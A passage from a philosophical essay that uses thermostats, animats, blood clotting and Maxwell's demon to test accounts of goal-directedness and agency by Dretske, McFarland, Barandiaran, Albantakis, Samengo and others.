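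Dretske answers this in his 1988 book *Explaining Behavior* by distinguishing indicating something from having the function of indicating it. One thing indicates another, in his sense, if it occurs only when the other is present, so an indicator cannot be wrong. If a lamp beside the thermostat warms the strip in a cold room, the strip's shape does not indicate that the room is warm. But something that has the *function* of indicating can fail to perform it, and then it misrepresents. The strip has the function of indicating the room's temperature, so here the thermostat misrepresents the room as warm.

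The thermostat passes so far, but Dretske also required that a state control behaviour *because of* what it indicates. He distinguished a triggering cause, which explains why something happens now, from a structuring cause, which explains why one event leads to another at all. *The Nature of Consciousness* gives the example of a thermostat that turns on the furnace both because the temperature has fallen and because somebody designed it to do so. The engineer connected the strip to the furnace because she knew what its bending indicated. In an animal that learns, its own experience makes the connection. Dretske thought that the content of a state explains the system's own behaviour only in this second case.

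We can test this demand with an imaginary thermostat that learns. It has switches for a heater, a fan and a lamp, and at first uses them at random. Whenever the room moves closer to 20 degrees, it strengthens the link between the current temperature reading and the switch it has just used. After a week, it reliably turns on the heater when the room is cold. If an electrician replaced the heater with an air conditioner, the thermostat would eventually stop using that switch in the cold. It therefore has the stronger kind of action selection that an ordinary thermostat lacks.

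Suppose a factory copies the trained device exactly, including its ability to learn. The two devices have the same parts and would do the same things in any future situation. On Dretske's account, the original is the only one whose strip controls the heater because of what it indicates, since the copy hasn't learned anything. That may be correct about how the wiring arose, but it would be strange if only the original were trying to warm the room.

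The learning also depended on something that already favoured 20 degrees over other temperatures, since otherwise nothing would have determined which links to strengthen. The set point came before the learning, which only produced a way of reaching it. Dretske's demand therefore seems to explain how a system acquires beliefs about the means to a goal better than it explains why the system has that goal.

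### McFarland's three kinds of system

A different way to strengthen representation is to require an explicit representation of the goal. The zoologist David McFarland drew three distinctions that help here:

- A *goal-achieving* system changes its behaviour when it arrives at the goal, but its surroundings largely determine whether it gets there. A bird that wanders across a lawn and pecks when it comes upon a seed might be one.
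- A *goal-seeking* system tends to reach the goal because of how it is built, without explicitly representing it. A marble in a bowl fits this description.
- A *goal-directed* system contains an explicit representation of the goal, which helps to direct its behaviour.

In *Goals, No-Goals and Own Goals* (McFarland, Montefiore and colleagues, 1989), McFarland questions whether the scientific study of animal behaviour needs the concept of a goal, while the philosopher Alan Montefiore argues that we cannot understand human behaviour without it.

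His classification separates thermostats that have a dial from those that don't. Some thermostats without a dial have only a metal disc that snaps into a different shape at one temperature. The disc's shape both measures the temperature and determines when the heater switches, so no separate part represents the target temperature, and the device is goal-seeking at most. A thermostat with a dial has a contact that someone can move without moving the strip, and the system compares the positions of the contact and the strip. McCarthy noticed a similar choice when he considered giving his thermostat one belief about what the temperature is and another about what it should be, but he thought it unclear whether this description was better. We can decide for a particular thermostat by opening the case and checking whether a separate part represents the target temperature.

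McFarland's requirement excludes the disc but not the dial. Someone who wants to exclude both could also require that the representation can combine with information learned separately. A rat's representation of a food pellet can combine with the later discovery that the pellets now make it ill, whereas the contact's position can combine only with the bend of a strip. This difference is a good reason to deny that the thermostat has a goal in the psychologists' sense, though the psychologists never thought it had one.

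### Making the goal the system's own

The householder chose 20 degrees, and the thermostat gains nothing from it. Perhaps a goal-directed system must have a goal of its *own*. *Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009) develops this idea in three conditions. They are conditions for agency rather than goal-directedness, but the paper uses "goal" and "norm" interchangeably for simple systems.

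1. **Individuality.** The system must distinguish itself from its surroundings, so that its boundary does not depend on an observer.
2. **Interactional asymmetry.** It must be a source of activity, and not just something that outside forces push around.
3. **Normativity.** It must regulate what it does according to norms of its own, which it can fail to meet.

They express the asymmetry in three equations. S is the state of the system, E is the state of its environment, and Q is a set of conditions that govern how the two affect each other:

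dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)

dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)

Δp = H_T(S), where p belongs to Q.

In the first two equations, system and environment influence each other equally. In the third, the system changes one of the conditions, p, during some period T. A diver's fall, for example, is almost the same as that of someone who slips off the cliff, but the diver began it by changing her relation to the ground. This also explains how a gliding vulture can be acting even though the wind supplies the energy.

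The thermostat seems to pass this test, if S is the state of its strip and switch, E is the temperature of the room, and p is whether the heater is on. It fails the other two. Barandiaran and colleagues require an individual to be a network of processes that depend on one another and would run down in isolation, and its norms to come from what the network needs to keep going. A thermostat can lie in a drawer for years without running down. The last row of this table applies their conditions to the thermostat; the other rows report each source's own verdict.

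| System | Individual? | Source of the activity? | Norm of its own? | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
| Cell taking in water by passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kitten warmed by its mother | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Bacterium swimming toward food | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Thermostat with its heater | No | Yes | No | No |

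Barandiaran and colleagues think non-living things could also be agents, since other kinds of network might sustain themselves too. Barandiaran (2025) restates the view in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, saying that goals take the place of equilibria in agents.

López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, apply a similar requirement to goal-directedness itself. They define it as activity biased toward keeping the system viable, and reserve "agency" for systems that also anticipate. They think returning to a stable state is too weak a condition, because flames, hurricanes, thermostats and cells all have stable patterns of behaviour. A cell's norms come from its own organisation, while a thermostat's come from a user or designer.

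### Whose goal it is and whether there is one

An obvious reply is that these conditions determine whose goal it is, not whether there is one. A courier who takes a parcel to an address somebody else chose is still trying to get it there. Ohmura, Carr and Kuniyoshi (2026), in *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency*, separate the two questions by placing goal-directedness at the lowest of four levels, below switching between goals, generating goals and being the true originator of one's acts. Babcock and McShea (2024), in *Agency as Internal Control*, likewise derive their view of agency from a separate theory of goal-directedness.

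The courier is an imperfect parallel because she accepted the job and could refuse it. A thermostat example avoids the question of consent. Suppose a thermostat's battery fails below minus 20 degrees. In a Siberian hut, the thermostat helps keep itself working by heating the hut. In a similar hut in Sicily, it would work whether or not it heated anything. Even in Siberia, it falls far short of an organism, because it doesn't make or repair its own parts. But if contributing to its own survival were what gave it a goal, moving it from Sicily to Siberia would bring it closer to having one. The thermostat seems to be doing the same thing in both places, even though only in Siberia does it benefit from the heating.

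People can also pursue goals that threaten their survival, as hunger strikers do. Barandiaran and colleagues can allow for this because they think norms may come from a person's psychological or social identity as well as her body. That is reasonable, but it means biological self-maintenance does not determine her goal.

The reply doesn't fit well with a faulty thermostat, though. Suppose a screw slips inside it, so that it keeps the room at 23 degrees when the dial says 20. The contact, the returns after disturbances and the corrections now all point to 23, a temperature nobody chose. If the only goal is the householder's, it is 20 degrees, and the four features identify the wrong goal. If the goal is 23, it isn't any person's, so the thermostat can't have borrowed it from the householder.

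The best answer is probably that the thermostat's goal is now 23 degrees, while its function is still to keep the room at 20. We can predict what the heater will do from the goal, and the function explains why the householder will call an electrician. The same distinction resolves Bedau's example of a body that regulates its blood at 93 percent water. The body could be directed at 93 percent while failing in its function of keeping the blood at 90 percent. Someone who thinks a goal must be good for something will reject this answer, but the feature they find missing is then value rather than ownership.

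### Blood clots and mistakes

Hill, Oderberg and colleagues (2025), in *Mistakes in action*, make success and failure part of goal-directedness. They require action that can be early or late, too strong or too weak, and correct or mistaken, judged by how well a living thing gets on in its environment. They distinguish being goal-directed from "having a goal" because they think the second phrase adds an explanation to what is supposed to be a description.

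Their main example is blood clotting. Platelets, the cell fragments that start a clot, respond to a short sequence of amino acids in the protein collagen rather than to injury itself. Injury exposes collagen, so this response usually causes clotting at the right time, but a clot can also form where it shouldn't and block an artery.

A thermostat has much the same structure. Its strip responds to its own temperature, which usually tracks the room's but can be raised by a lamp. Its heating can start too late or go on too long. Hill and colleagues would presumably still exclude it, because it is not alive and nothing goes well or badly for it. But nothing much goes well or badly for a platelet either. The body benefits from the clot, just as the household benefits from the heat. To treat the two cases differently, they would have to say that a platelet is part of the body in a way that a thermostat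 is not part of the household, and the distinction would then depend heavily on where one system ends and another begins.

### Two evolved artificial organisms

Albantakis (2017), in *A Tale of Two Animats*, offers a way to find a system's boundary from its wiring. Simulated creatures called animats move left and right to catch falling blocks of size 1 and avoid those of size 3. Each animat has a network of at most two sensors, two motors and four hidden elements. Fifty separate populations started with no connections in their networks and evolved for 60,000 generations, with the best performers leaving more offspring. Perfect performers evolved in 13 of the populations.

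Albantakis compares two of these perfect animats. In one, signals pass only forward, from the sensors through the hidden elements to the motors, while in the other the hidden elements also affect each other. Six of the 13 successful populations evolved such feedback, so these connections gave no obvious advantage in this task.

She then applies integrated information theory, a disputed theory of consciousness. Its central quantity, Φ, measures roughly how much information a system would lose if it were cut at its weakest point. A network whose signals only go forward has a Φ of zero, because at least one part is unaffected by the rest. Albantakis concludes that the hidden elements with feedback form a single entity with its own boundary, while the other animat's network is only "a cascade of switches". In her view, a goal can be meaningful for a system itself only if that system is unified.

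The experiment shows that a network can perform perfectly without being integrated, and that an observer who watched only the catching could not tell whether a network was integrated. It does not show that the integrated animat has a goal. Albantakis says that animats are "still a long way" from having intrinsic goals, which she thinks would require an enormous number of mechanisms. The experiment also does not show that the unintegrated animat lacks a goal, unless we already accept that goals require a positive Φ.

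A small change could give a thermostat some integration. McCarthy's thermostat leaves the heat alone when the room is within a degree of its setting, so something has to stay on or off. An electronic version might use a latch, two logic gates that each receive the other's output. Like the hidden elements of the integrated animat, the gates constrain each other, so the latch probably has a positive Φ. Yet replacing a metal switch with a latch seems unlikely to determine whether a thermostat has a goal.

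### Samengo on where the system ends

Samengo (2017), in *The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior*, argues that the observer decides where the boundary lies. She starts from the fact that a goal-directed system can reach the same end from many beginnings, so its final state contains less information about how it started. Because the laws of physics are ultimately reversible, that information cannot vanish and must have left the system.

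Samengo's example is Maxwell's demon, an imaginary creature that operates a small door between two chambers of gas. The demon lets molecules pass from right to left but not back, until they are all on the left. Suppose there are 100 molecules, and count only which chamber each is in. At the start there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible arrangements, so recording the actual one takes 100 bits. At the end there is only one possible arrangement, which takes 0 bits to record. But the demon has recorded where each molecule started, so its memory now holds those 100 bits. If we treat the gas alone as the system, many starting arrangements lead to the same final one, and Samengo says that we can describe the gas as wanting to shrink. If we include the demon, different starting states still lead to different final states, and the system no longer appears to have a goal.

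A heated room works the same way. Whether it starts at 10 degrees or 15, it ends at about 20. You can't tell from a thermometer where it started, but you can from the gas meter, because a colder room takes more fuel to heat. So the different starting points lead to the same end state only if the meter, and much else, is left out of the system.

Samengo seems right that convergence depends on the boundary, but she also claims that any system whose entropy falls has a goal that someone could ascribe to it. (Entropy here is the amount of information needed to specify the system's state.) By that standard the marble counts as goal-directed again, since the information about its starting point leaves as heat. She adds that ascribing a goal is worthwhile only if it predicts well enough to justify the effort of using it. If the demon worked only on weekdays, for example, "the gas wants to shrink"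 would predict poorly on Saturdays. This limits when the description is useful, but it doesn't exclude a marble in a bowl, which settles at the bottom every time.

Her conclusion that agents with purposes are constructions of observers does not follow from the fact that whether a system has a purpose depends on where we draw its boundary. Whether a company made a profit also depends on which subsidiaries we include, but once we have chosen them, an accountant can still get the answer wrong. Likewise, once we have drawn a boundary around some equipment, it is a matter of fact whether the equipment registers an error and acts to reduce it.

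A system's goal depends on what we count as part of the system. McCarthy would still say that a thermostat knows the room is cold after somebody has cut its wires, because saying so helps in repairing it. But a thermostat without a heater does not return the room to any temperature, so it lacks persistence. With a heater, it has all four features and is directed at 20 degrees. If we include the householder, the larger system is directed at her comfort. When she has a fever and turns the dial up to 23, the set point changes but the larger system's goal does not.

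Barandiaran and colleagues and Albantakis would allow only boundaries that a system produces itself. Observers could then no longer choose the boundary, but some standard examples of goal-directed systems would be excluded. The kidneys and muscles that keep human blood at 90 percent water do not form a self-maintaining individual, and biologists chose to group them because of what they do together. If that group has a goal, as Nagel thought, then a system can have a goal without producing its own boundary.
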